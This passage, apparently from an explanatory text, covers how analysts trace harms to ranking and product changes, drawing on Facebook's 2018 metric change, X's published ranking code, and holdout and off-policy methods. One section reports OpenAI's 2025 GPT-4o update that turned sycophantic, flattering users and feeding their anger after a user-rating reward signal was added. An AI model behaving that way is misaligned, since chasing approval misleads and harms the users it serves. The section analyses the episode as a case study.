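These shares add up to the total. Two changes that play the same part get the same share, and a change that never makes a difference gets nothing. Shapley proved that no other rule meets these three conditions and also allows the shares of two separate harms to be added.

However, the conditions are judgements about what makes a division fair, and nobody can check them by looking at the feed. Someone could reasonably attribute 3 of the 4 posts to B because the team that launched B knew A was already there.

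The shares also depend on how we count decisions. Suppose B consisted of two decisions, one to collect strangers' posts and one to show them, and neither has any effect without the other. With three decisions to order, A's share falls from 2 to about 1.67, and the other two get about 1.17 each. Users see the same feed, but A looks less harmful because the team behind B split its work into two decisions.

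### Testing several changes at once

A *factorial test* measures every combination in the table. Software assigns A and B by separate coin tosses, so a quarter of users get each combination. Analysts can then calculate the *interaction*, the part of the effect that occurs only when both changes are present, which here is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

Large platforms run something like this by accident, since they test many changes on the same users at the same time. But analysts usually look at one test at a time, so the effect they measure depends on what share of users have the other change. A company could record the effect of A as 1 if nobody has B, 2 if a random half of users have it, or 3 if everybody does.

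Interactions are also harder to detect. An interaction is the difference between two differences, each measured on only half of the users, so detecting one takes about four times as many users as detecting a direct effect of the same size.

The bigger obstacle is that the number of combinations doubles with every change. Twenty on-off changes give 1,048,576 combinations. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, which would have allowed about 220 users per combination. With 28 changes, there would have been more combinations than users. Companies test far more changes than that; *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* reports that the thirteen organisations at one meeting had together tested more than 100,000 treatments.

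Analysts can avoid testing every combination of changes if they assume that changes interact only in pairs. For 20 changes, a large test could then estimate the 20 individual effects and 190 pairwise interactions. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about nine or ten of those pairs would look significant even if none of them interacted. A year with 500 launches has 124,750 pairs. If a harm occurs only when three particular changes are combined, analysts who allow only for pairs will either miss it or wrongly attribute it to a pair.

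A factorial test is also hard to run in practice. It needs all the changes to be ready at once, but staff design June's change to suit the feed that January's change produced. Many of the combinations would be products that nobody would have built.

### Measuring a whole period's launches together

Companies that want to know the combined effect of many changes often stop trying to separate them and withhold them all from one group of users, called a holdout. According to *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post by Statsig, which sells testing software, most product teams on Facebook's main app do this every six months. Each team keeps 1 to 5 percent of users off its new features, compares them with everyone else at the end, then gives them the features and starts a new holdout.

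Spotify's *Lesson 4* describes a version in which the test starts after the period ends, when people in the holdout receive all the changes at once. If the test is short, it would miss slow effects.

In the example, a holdout from both changes gives the right total, 4. Adding a holdout for each team would show that A adds 3 for people who already have B, and that B adds 3 for people who already have A. Since these sum to more than 4, the two teams' changes make each other worse. A company that already runs both kinds of holdout could make this comparison without a new experiment, though the groups are small and a modest gap could easily be chance.

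### Why the winning tests add up to too much

A company that adds up the gains from all the tests it launched usually gets a larger total than it measures with a holdout. Ten tests with a 1 percent gain each don't guarantee a combined gain of 10 percent, partly because changes interact, according to Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?*

Interactions between changes make the sum of their measured effects wrong only if the company tests each change on a feed without the other. Suppose the company instead launches A first and measures 1, then tests B on a feed that already has A and measures 3. The sum is 4, which matches the holdout. Eppo, another seller of testing software, considers interactions between experiments rare. It also mentions that people may respond to a new feature mainly because it is new, so early gains can fade.

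Eppo thinks the *winner's curse* can be the strongest cause of the gap between the summed gains from tests and the gain measured in a holdout. A company launches the changes that did well in tests, and some of those did well by luck. Suppose 1,000 changes have no effect on time spent, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 percent. About 25 of them will pass the usual significance threshold in the good direction, with an average measured gain of 0.23 percent. If the company launches all 25, it will report a total gain of nearly 6 percent, while the holdout will show no gain.

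Most companies' changes are a mixture of useless and useful ones, so the usual remedy is to discount every result. In its simplest form,

corrected effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ is the standard error of the test and τ is the typical size of the true effects across all the changes the company tries. If both are 0.1 percent, the factor is one half, and launched tests that add up to 6 percent are really worth about 3. This works whatever threshold the company uses for launching, but it assumes that the true effects average zero and follow a bell curve.

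Running bigger tests reduces the problem because σ shrinks, but running more tests does not. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias remains even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of people.

The simple correction can understate a real success. It would count a change that truly raises time spent by 0.3 percent as raising it by only half that. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) proposed a version that discounts unusually large results less. With the numbers above, it would reduce a measured gain of 0.3 percent to 0.21 rather than 0.15. The researchers, who work at Meta, checked the method on 167 of the company's experiments that staff had repeated on new samples. On average, the simple correction came 12 percent closer to the repeats than the raw results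 did, and the new one came 21 percent closer. The repeats contain chance errors too, so even a perfect correction would not have matched them exactly.

*Overcoming the winner's curse*, from Amazon, makes the same choice between adding up raw effects and adding up corrected ones. Which of the two the company recorded matters a good deal to someone tracing an effect years later.

### Harms too small for any one test

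Selection by luck makes harms look smaller than they are, because a company that rejects changes with visibly bad results keeps the harmful ones that happened to look better than they were.

Suppose staff try 200 changes in a year, and each one makes users 0.001 standard deviations more hostile. They test each change on 100,000 people per group, which gives a standard error of about 0.0045, and reject any that shows a statistically significant harm. Only about 4 percent of the tests find one, slightly more than the 2.5 percent expected if the changes were harmless, so the company launches about 192 of the 200 changes.

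Together, those 192 changes add 0.19 SD of hostility. If the outcome were affective polarisation, that would equal about nine years of the American trend. But the harms measured in the 192 tests add up to only about 0.11 SD, because the eight rejected tests were the ones in which chance had made the harm look worst. This shortfall arises even though nobody cheated or made a mistake in any single test.

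A holdout of 100,000 people would easily detect the total effect. An analyst with access to the old results might also detect it by adding up all 200 estimates, including the insignificant ones and those for the eight rejected changes. If the tests are independent, the expected sum is 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.06. That would be fairly strong evidence that the changes tend to be harmful, but it wouldn't show that any particular change was. Both methods require the company to have measured hostility.

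All this depends on the small effects going in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to add or remove 0.001 SD, the typical total after 200 changes would be about 0.014 SD, which hardly matters. Shared metrics are one reason to expect a common direction. If hundreds of people spend a year trying to increase comments, and angry posts get more comments, many of their launches will probably favour angry posts. In that case it makes more sense to trace the harm to the choice of metric than to any single launch. Facebook made such a choice in 2018, and leaked documents record much of what followed.

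### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In November the News Feed team decided to aim for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a metric that gave points for each kind of interaction. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, reports that staff had little more than a month to choose the points. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback felt meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response.

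| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz's (2021) *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, lists both 5 and 30.

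Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. So a stranger's comment was worth 9 points and a stranger's like was worth 0.3. A five-word comment earned the same points whether it was kind or insulting.

These points were used to keep score, unlike X's weights, which multiply predictions about a single post. They affected feeds because staff then looked for ranking weights that would raise the score. According to Eckles, staff might also require that revenue not fall too far.

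Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 and presented it as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than talking to friends. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the new metric three times on some users before the launch, at various strengths.

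#### What the company found

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to the internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, or if the two documents compare different versions or periods.

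But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and pressured BuzzFeed's staff to make bad content. Peretti had an interest in saying so, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of the year. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This is only a correlation, since a provocative article may attract both clicks and angry comments whatever the ranking does.

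The most worrying reports came from political parties. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the algorithm change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

If the parties were right, a user-level test would have missed most of the harm, because a party writes the same posts for both groups. But parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own insults, and the researchers had no similar parties unaffected by the change to compare them with. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a study that found a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on public political pages in Spain. The study covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so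 it starts during a national crisis and before the new metric was introduced.

The best evidence concerns one component of the ranking, called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's position if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. When Facebook tested reducing this component for posts about politics and health, false content spread less. Staff could isolate this part of the change because they could reduce it without altering the rest.

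The other parts may have had different effects. According to one internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful, and these posts were more trustworthy, so the emphasis on friends may have helped while the emphasis on reshares did harm. A single yes-or-no test of the whole change would have combined these effects. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal document about a survey of users on a 2018 ranking holdout. Like any test on users, the survey couldn't show how parties would have behaved without the change.

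#### The adjustments that followed

Anyone tracing a later event to the 2018 decision also has to allow for what Facebook did next:

| When | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| By September 2018 | Put less emphasis on MSI and more on video in 11 countries, after MSI had reduced daily use on Android phones in India |
| Spring 2020 | Cut downstream MSI for political and health posts |
| About October 2020 | Cut the angry reaction from 1.5 points to zero, and stopped counting deleted and one-character comments |
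| August 2021 | Expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts |

The angry reaction had been worth 5 points at launch, so the same reaction earned a post three different scores in under three years. The final choice was between 0 and 0.5. According to a planning document, staff consulted the communications department about which would be "more externally defendable", so the zero can't be read as an estimate of how much harm angry reactions did.

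In 2020, staff asked to extend the cut in downstream MSI to other kinds of post. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but wouldn't launch it if it reduced MSI much, according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team. The repair was therefore judged by the same metric that had encouraged the problem. A Facebook employee proposed in an internal note making the cut for all posts in countries at high risk of violence, because the software that recognised political posts missed many of them there. In the comments, a colleague pointed out that some of the supporting data came only from the United States.

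#### Facebook's reply

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The company's statement in the Fox Business article *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* also said that research showed meaningful contact with friends and family on the platform was better for people than the alternative. The spokeswoman who talked to Metz said MSI had not been a "sea change", since Facebook had already been counting likes, comments and shares.

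Stone was answering a much stronger claim than Facebook's data scientists had made. They wrote that the ranking had unhealthy side effects on politics and news, which could be true even if division had been growing for fifty years. The spokeswoman's point is more useful. If the old ranking also rewarded comments, the 2018 decision's effect comes only from rewarding them more, and critics who compare MSI with a feed that ignores comments will overstate that effect.

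In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of quoting leaked material selectively to make complicated questions look simple, and denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. Outsiders do have only fragments, and some of the memos record opinions. But Facebook could have answered most of these doubts by publishing the August 2018 tests.

Based on the evidence made public so far, downstream MSI probably helped false content spread. The wider change plausibly made some parties more negative, though nobody has measured by how much. None of the documents described here measures the wider change's effect on political hostility among users.

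### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that had passed its tests. ChatGPT has no feed, but OpenAI also had difficulty telling which of several changes launched together had caused an effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Teams tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and tested it. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff give each signal a weight, much as a platform weights likes and comments.

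OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the model that combined them was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

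Suppose the main signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer, and each of two new signals adds 0.3. With only one new signal, a flattering answer still loses 0.2 points and training discourages flattery, but with both it gains 0.1 and training encourages it. Removing either new signal would prevent this, so again there is no factual answer to how much of the flattery each one caused.

OpenAI hasn't shown that this is what happened, and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The ratings signal might have caused most of the flattery alone, or each change might have added a little that nobody noticed. The separate tests can't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and the changes "looked beneficial individually" only on the things it measured. Memory's role is also uncertain. OpenAI saw it make flattery worse in some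 cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

For the same reason, testing the combination didn't help. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the finished model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers sensed that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Managers weighed the testers' vague unease against the good results and chose to launch.

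The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. In hindsight, he was clearly right about this launch. Whether testers' impressions should generally take priority is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

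OpenAI also blamed its choice of measure. In its first account, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy flattering answers at first but be worse off after a month of them.

The company then changed how it reviews launches. It said it would:

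- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to what expert testers report
- let some volunteers try certain updates early and comment on them
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

These measures should make it easier to stop a bad combination of changes, but they wouldn't show which part of it caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI could train versions of the model with some of the changes left out and give them all the same fixed set of questions. This would avoid the spillovers between users that make such tests difficult on a social network. Testing every combination of three changes would require only eight versions, but ten changes would require 1,024.

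## Reconstructing a past decision from stored records

OpenAI could withdraw the model update that flattered users within about a day because it still had the previous model. Working out what a ranking change did three years ago also requires old copies, both of the ranker and of the posts it could choose from. With good records, an analyst can work out what an old ranker would have shown, and sometimes how people would have reacted in the next few minutes. Records can't replace a missing experiment for measuring slower effects or effects on the people who write the posts.

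One missing record can cast doubt on a careful experiment, as happened when the 2020 chronological-feed paper left out Facebook's emergency measures.

### What a company would need to keep

| Record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Test assignments | Compare people whom software assigned to different versions, even years later |
| Actual exposure | Separate the posts people saw from the posts the server sent |
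| Candidate posts | See what the ranker passed over |
| Scores | Work out why one post beat another |
| Propensities | Estimate how people would have reacted to a different rule |
| Model and settings versions | Run the old ranker again |
| Launch dates, including partial releases | Match changes to jumps in other data |
| Decision memo | Learn which alternative managers rejected |
| Outcomes beyond engagement | Study harm as well as clicks |

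Old test assignments are especially valuable because they preserve a real experiment. If a company tested a change in 2023 and looked only at time spent, an analyst with the assignments could later check whether the treatment group blocked more people. This works only for outcomes that somebody recorded, so the analyst could not measure how lonely participants felt in 2023 if nobody asked them then.

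Measuring a decision's effect requires a specific alternative to compare it with, and Facebook's planning memo provides one. Without the memo, an outsider would compare the angry reaction's new value of zero with its old value of 1.5 points, rather than with the 0.5 points that staff nearly chose.

### One request for a feed

Suppose Dana opens X at 8:15 one morning. The README that X (2026) published with its code describes what happens next, and a good log would record each step.

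The system fetches Dana's recent likes and replies, the accounts she follows and the posts it has already served her. The log has to copy this information because it will change within hours. The log also records which tests Dana is in. The system then gathers candidate posts and removes some, such as duplicates and posts by people she has blocked. The log lists the remaining posts and records which filter removed each of the others. It then records the model's predictions, with the versions of the model and the weights. Finally, it records the order of the posts and which ones reached Dana's screen, since she may stop after two.

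Here are four of the candidates, all from accounts Dana follows. The scores use X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, or 20 for a reply to a mutual with the July 2026 boost:

| Post | Author | P(like) | P(reply) | Score without boost | Score with boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mutual | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| B | Not a mutual | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | Not a mutual | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
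| D | Mutual | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

A log this detailed takes up a lot of space. If each request has 2,000 candidates with 60 predictions each, and a prediction takes 4 bytes, the predictions alone take up 480 kilobytes per request, or 480 terabytes a day for a billion daily requests. Keeping a random one in a thousand requests would cut this to about half a terabyte and still leave a million requests a day, which is plenty for estimating averages. But someone who wants to know whether a new ranking led a particular harasser to her post would rarely find the harasser's request in the sample.

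### Replaying the old ranker

In a *replay*, an analyst runs stored candidates through a different ranker to see what it would have displayed. If Dana looks at two posts, she sees A and B with the boost and would have seen B and C without it, so the boost replaced C with A for this request. Repeating this for a million requests would show how far the boost moved ragebait down people's feeds, which is part of what Bier credited it with, but not whether people also wrote less ragebait.

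X's design makes replay easier because the model scores each post without considering the other candidates, so a stored score remains valid if the list changes. The penalty for several posts by one author does depend on the rest of the list, so the analyst has to recalculate it.

The stored candidates may not be enough, however. If the old system searched for posts differently, its top choice may never have entered the log. The log also has to contain any labels that a language model gave the posts, because a saved copy of the model and its instructions may not reproduce them. For example, X's September 2025 code can attach labels such as "spam" from Grok, X's language model. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that an auditor who reruns the model on the same post may get a different label.

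Replay doesn't show what Dana would have done with post C. The model's predictions imply 0.05 replies with the boost and 0.04 without it, but the same predictions were used to choose the posts. If the model is wrong about how people answer their mutuals, this estimate will be wrong too. X's model also doesn't predict whether Dana will be angrier next month.

Errors accumulate after the first request. If Dana had seen C at 8:15, she might have liked it, and the ranker would have used that information to choose her posts at noon. But the stored noon request contains her history after seeing A, so replaying a week of requests one by one doesn't reconstruct the week she would have had.

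### Inverse-propensity weighting

An analyst can estimate how users would have reacted under a different rule if the system made some of its choices at random and recorded the probabilities. Suppose the logged rule showed an angry post with probability 0.2 and a calm one with probability 0.8, while the other rule would have used probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. To match the other rule's mix of posts, the analyst counts each record of an angry post 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each record of a calm post 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times.

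| In 1,000 requests | Angry post | Calm post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Hostile replies | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Weight | 3 | 0.5 | |
| Weighted hostile replies | 60 | 8 | 68 |

The other rule would have produced about 68 hostile replies per 1,000 requests instead of 36. This method is called *inverse-propensity weighting*, and its formula is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [q(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

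where n is the number of requests, xᵢ is what the system knew about the user, aᵢ is the post it showed and rᵢ is the outcome. The propensity p is the probability that the logged rule would show that post, and q is the probability under the other rule. The method works because chance decided who saw the angry post, as in an experiment. An analyst can use logs from before a launch to estimate the new rule, or logs from after it to estimate the old one.

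#### Posts the logged rule never showed

The method fails if the logged rule had no chance of showing a post that the other rule would show. Suppose the logged rule had always picked the calm post and got 20 hostile replies in 1,000 requests. Each record would get a weight of 0.4, so the estimate would be 8 hostile replies instead of 68.

Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that the missing posts push the estimate downwards, because the formula in effect gives them an outcome of zero. The same bias that makes a new ranking look worse than it is to a company measuring sales makes a harmful ranking look safe to someone tracing harm. The weights should average about 1, so their average of 0.4 here is a warning sign.

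This problem is common because large systems often rank deterministically. The same candidates and scores always give the same order, so every other order has probability zero.

Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness in people's clicks instead. Even if the order never varies, a user clicks on the third item only some of the time. In their example, an item has a 20 percent chance of a click under the logged ranking and 48 percent under the new one, so each click on it counts 2.4 times. Analysts have to estimate these chances well, and the item has to appear somewhere in the logged feed. Analysts also have to assume that what happens after the click doesn't depend on the other items. That may be reasonable for buying shoes, but it is less so for hostility, because a post can anger people who scroll past without clicking.

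#### Weights that are too large

A post with a tiny propensity can dominate the estimate. In the public recommendation data that Shekhar and Howard used, propensities ranged from 0.00006 to 0.594. If another rule were certain to show the item with the lowest propensity, each record of that item would count almost 17,000 times, and one unusual user could change the result.

Analysts measure the loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each record's weight. In the example with hostile replies, it is 500 out of 1,000. In Shekhar and Howard's data it was 5.17 percent, so a million records would provide about as much information as 52,000 equally weighted ones. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but undercounts the posts that the logged rule rarely showed.

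#### Whole feeds

The difficulty grows quickly when the analyst evaluates a whole feed. If the system fills ten slots independently and the other rule is three times as likely to make each choice, the feed's weight is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Most possible feeds never appear in the log.

Analysts can weight each slot separately if they assume that one post doesn't affect how people react to another. That is doubtful for politics, since someone who has just read five furious posts may react differently to the sixth. Analysts can instead make the weaker assumption that people read from the top down and only earlier posts influence how they react to later ones, but the weights then grow with each slot.

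When the outcome depends on which posts appear but not on their order, an analyst needs the probability of the set. This means adding the probabilities of every order in which the system could have picked those posts, and ten posts have 3,628,800 orders. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) gives a method that works through subsets instead, of which ten posts have only 1,024. The method is exact if the chance of each pick depends on which posts the system has already picked and not on their order. It makes the calculation manageable, but it doesn't help with sets that the system never showed.

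#### Effects outside the request

Weighting a platform's logs can't add posts that nobody had written when the logs were recorded. Facebook's logs from 2017, for example, don't include the extra negative posts that a Polish party blamed on the 2018 change. Weighting also can't add missing replies from friends or habits that take years to form.

Shekhar and Howard mention related work arguing that evidence from logs should often lead to an online test rather than directly to a launch. For a past decision, the company could test the old rule again if it has kept a working copy, but the test would use today's users and posts.

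### Leaving a little of the ranking to chance

A platform can prevent many zero propensities by permanently randomising a small part of its feed. Suppose that in 1 percent of requests, the platform fills one of 35 slots with a random pick from the top 50 candidates. If a random pick is worth half as much to the user as the usual post, the average feed loses about 0.014 percent of its value.

With a billion requests a day, this gives 10 million random picks, or 200,000 for each place in the top 50. A service with a million requests a day would get only 200 for each place, while disrupting the same share of its users' requests. Small platforms would need to randomise a larger share or wait much longer.

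The average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm is spread. Most people would notice nothing, but a few would see something upsetting that the ranker had rightly placed low. Tanaka and colleagues report that companies avoid random ranking partly because it seems risky when there are so many items. Running the safety filters before the random pick would reduce this risk, but the log would then contain no reactions to filtered posts, so nobody could use it to evaluate the filters.

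X's 2025 code includes an option that randomises the weights instead of the posts. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it multiplies each weight by one plus a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the user and the day. The option is off by default, and readers can't tell from the code whether X uses it.

For tracing decisions, this could be more useful than random posts. If X used the option and logged the numbers, analysts could take any past day, even one that seemed unimportant at the time, and compare people who happened to have a heavy reply weight with people who had a light one. Slow effects would still be hard to see, because everyone's weights would change again the next day.

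### What published ranking code reveals

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its releases show how much an outsider can reconstruct about a past decision from code alone.

Code without weights shows the direction of a rule's effect but not its strength. When X published a rewritten system in January 2026, it withheld the weights "for security reasons". *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, from heise online, noted that readers could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted for it, but not by how much.

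Code without the trained model reveals even less. The ranking comes from what models learned from users' behaviour, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023. The same code would therefore produce a different feed if its models were trained on different records. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social platforms, told Engadget that the January release included the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

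Bekavac and Mayer looked for gaps in X's September 2025 code release, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they reached something missing. They found 13 gaps, including the ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels, and the real values of 30 ranking weights that the published code sets to zero.

They also traced one reply, by an author who pays for X's blue checkmark, to a viewer who doesn't follow that author. The code requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old, and the default settings multiply the reply's score by 0.75 twice, leaving 56 percent of it. X didn't release the model that produces the score.

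#### Why the versions matter

Comparing code releases can show that a company made a decision. The 2023 code multiplied paid-checkmark authors' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts are gone from the 2025 code or sit in parts that no longer run. The checkmark is still an input to the model, but its effect is unknown.

But nobody can tell from the code when the boosts ended. X published no substantial updates to the code between July 2023 and September 2025, then added 65,319 lines at once. Elon Musk, X's owner, had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. At that rate, X would have made at least 390 changes between the two releases, and an analyst can't match any of them to a sudden change in what people saw.

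Old code can also lead people to blame a rule that a platform has already dropped. The 2025 release still contained components from 2023 that the new system did not call. These components referred to 36 settings, including the old ranker's 17 weights. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that companies mark which parts are live and publish a new version whenever the real system changes.

Secondhand accounts of the 2023 release disagree on even its best-known numbers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets. Bekavac and Mayer put it at 27 likes, which is half as much, since a like was worth half a retweet. A dated copy of the settings file would quickly resolve the discrepancy.

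In January 2026, Musk promised to republish the code every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). By mid-May, X's README listed one update, dated 15 May, which came with a small demonstration model.

The August release was much better because it included the weights, the filters and the model configuration. X's Keith Coleman said people could run the ranker outside the company, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Frequent updates after that let a user track the "not interested" penalty from August to December.

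Outsiders can run a published ranker on invented data or data that volunteers donate, but they still can't replay the feeds X served last year because they don't have the users' histories and the candidate posts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes a similar point about training data, which is too sensitive to expect X to publish.

### How long to keep the records

A list of every post someone saw could reveal their politics, illnesses and sexuality to whoever stole it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as they need it for that purpose. An investigation that somebody may want to do one day is a weak purpose for keeping everything.

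X's code illustrates the conflict between research and privacy. Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral, and the system can log how many of each it served to each user. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses the label for ranking, and the logging is off by default. Researchers studying polarisation would value these counts. But inferring the politics of identifiable authors comes close to handling the political data that the GDPR specially protects, and the counts could also expose readers' interests.

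A company can reduce the conflict between keeping records and protecting users' privacy by setting different rules for different kinds of records. Settings, launch dates and memos contain little personal data, so it could keep them for decades. It could keep records of individual requests only for a random sample of users, remove the names, and delete the records after perhaps two years. Removing names gives limited protection, because the accounts a person follows can identify them. Two years is also too short to trace the slowest effects, which is a reason to ask some volunteers for permission to keep their records longer.

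Deleting posts can bias a replay. Suppose 10 percent of the posts in a feed were hostile, and users or moderators later delete 30 percent of the hostile posts and 5 percent of the rest. If the log drops the deleted posts too, only 7.6 percent of the feed will appear hostile in the replay. To avoid this, the company could keep a hostility score for each deleted post and discard the text.

A regulator can also order a company to stop deleting records. Early in 2026, X was under an EU order to preserve data about its algorithm through that year, according to Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X's New Algorithm*, an article credited to an AI author. Such an order protects only existing records, so it can't recover propensities that nobody recorded.

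### What an outside auditor could check

Bekavac and Mayer note that a company could publish one ranker and run another, and that outsiders currently can't tell. As a partial remedy, the company could publish a *cryptographic fingerprint* of its settings file every day, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. An auditor who obtains the file years later can check it against the fingerprint. A match would show that the company hadn't altered the file since publishing the fingerprint, but not that its servers had used the file.

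The auditor could check what the servers did by replaying logged requests from volunteers and comparing the results with recordings from the volunteers' browsers. Piccardi and colleagues already advise experimenters to record what participants see. If a hidden rule changed 1 percent of feeds, a random sample of 300 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one changed feed. Detecting a rule that changed one feed in 100,000 with the same probability would require about 300,000 requests, so the auditor should also look specifically at feeds that contain prominent accounts. The auditor would also need to know which test groups each volunteer was in, or an ordinary user-level test would look like a hidden rule.

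Individual users can check much less. Slashdot reports that X's "Under the Hood" page lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X has labelled their account or posts. The file helps people who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but it isn't available to a teenager who reads for hours and never posts.

Some questions about a ranker can be answered without anyone's reading history. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using the EU's data-access rules to ask X to score matched posts with the paid checkmark switched on and off. That would measure how much the checkmark changes a post's score today. Measuring its effect in 2024 would require the model X was running then.
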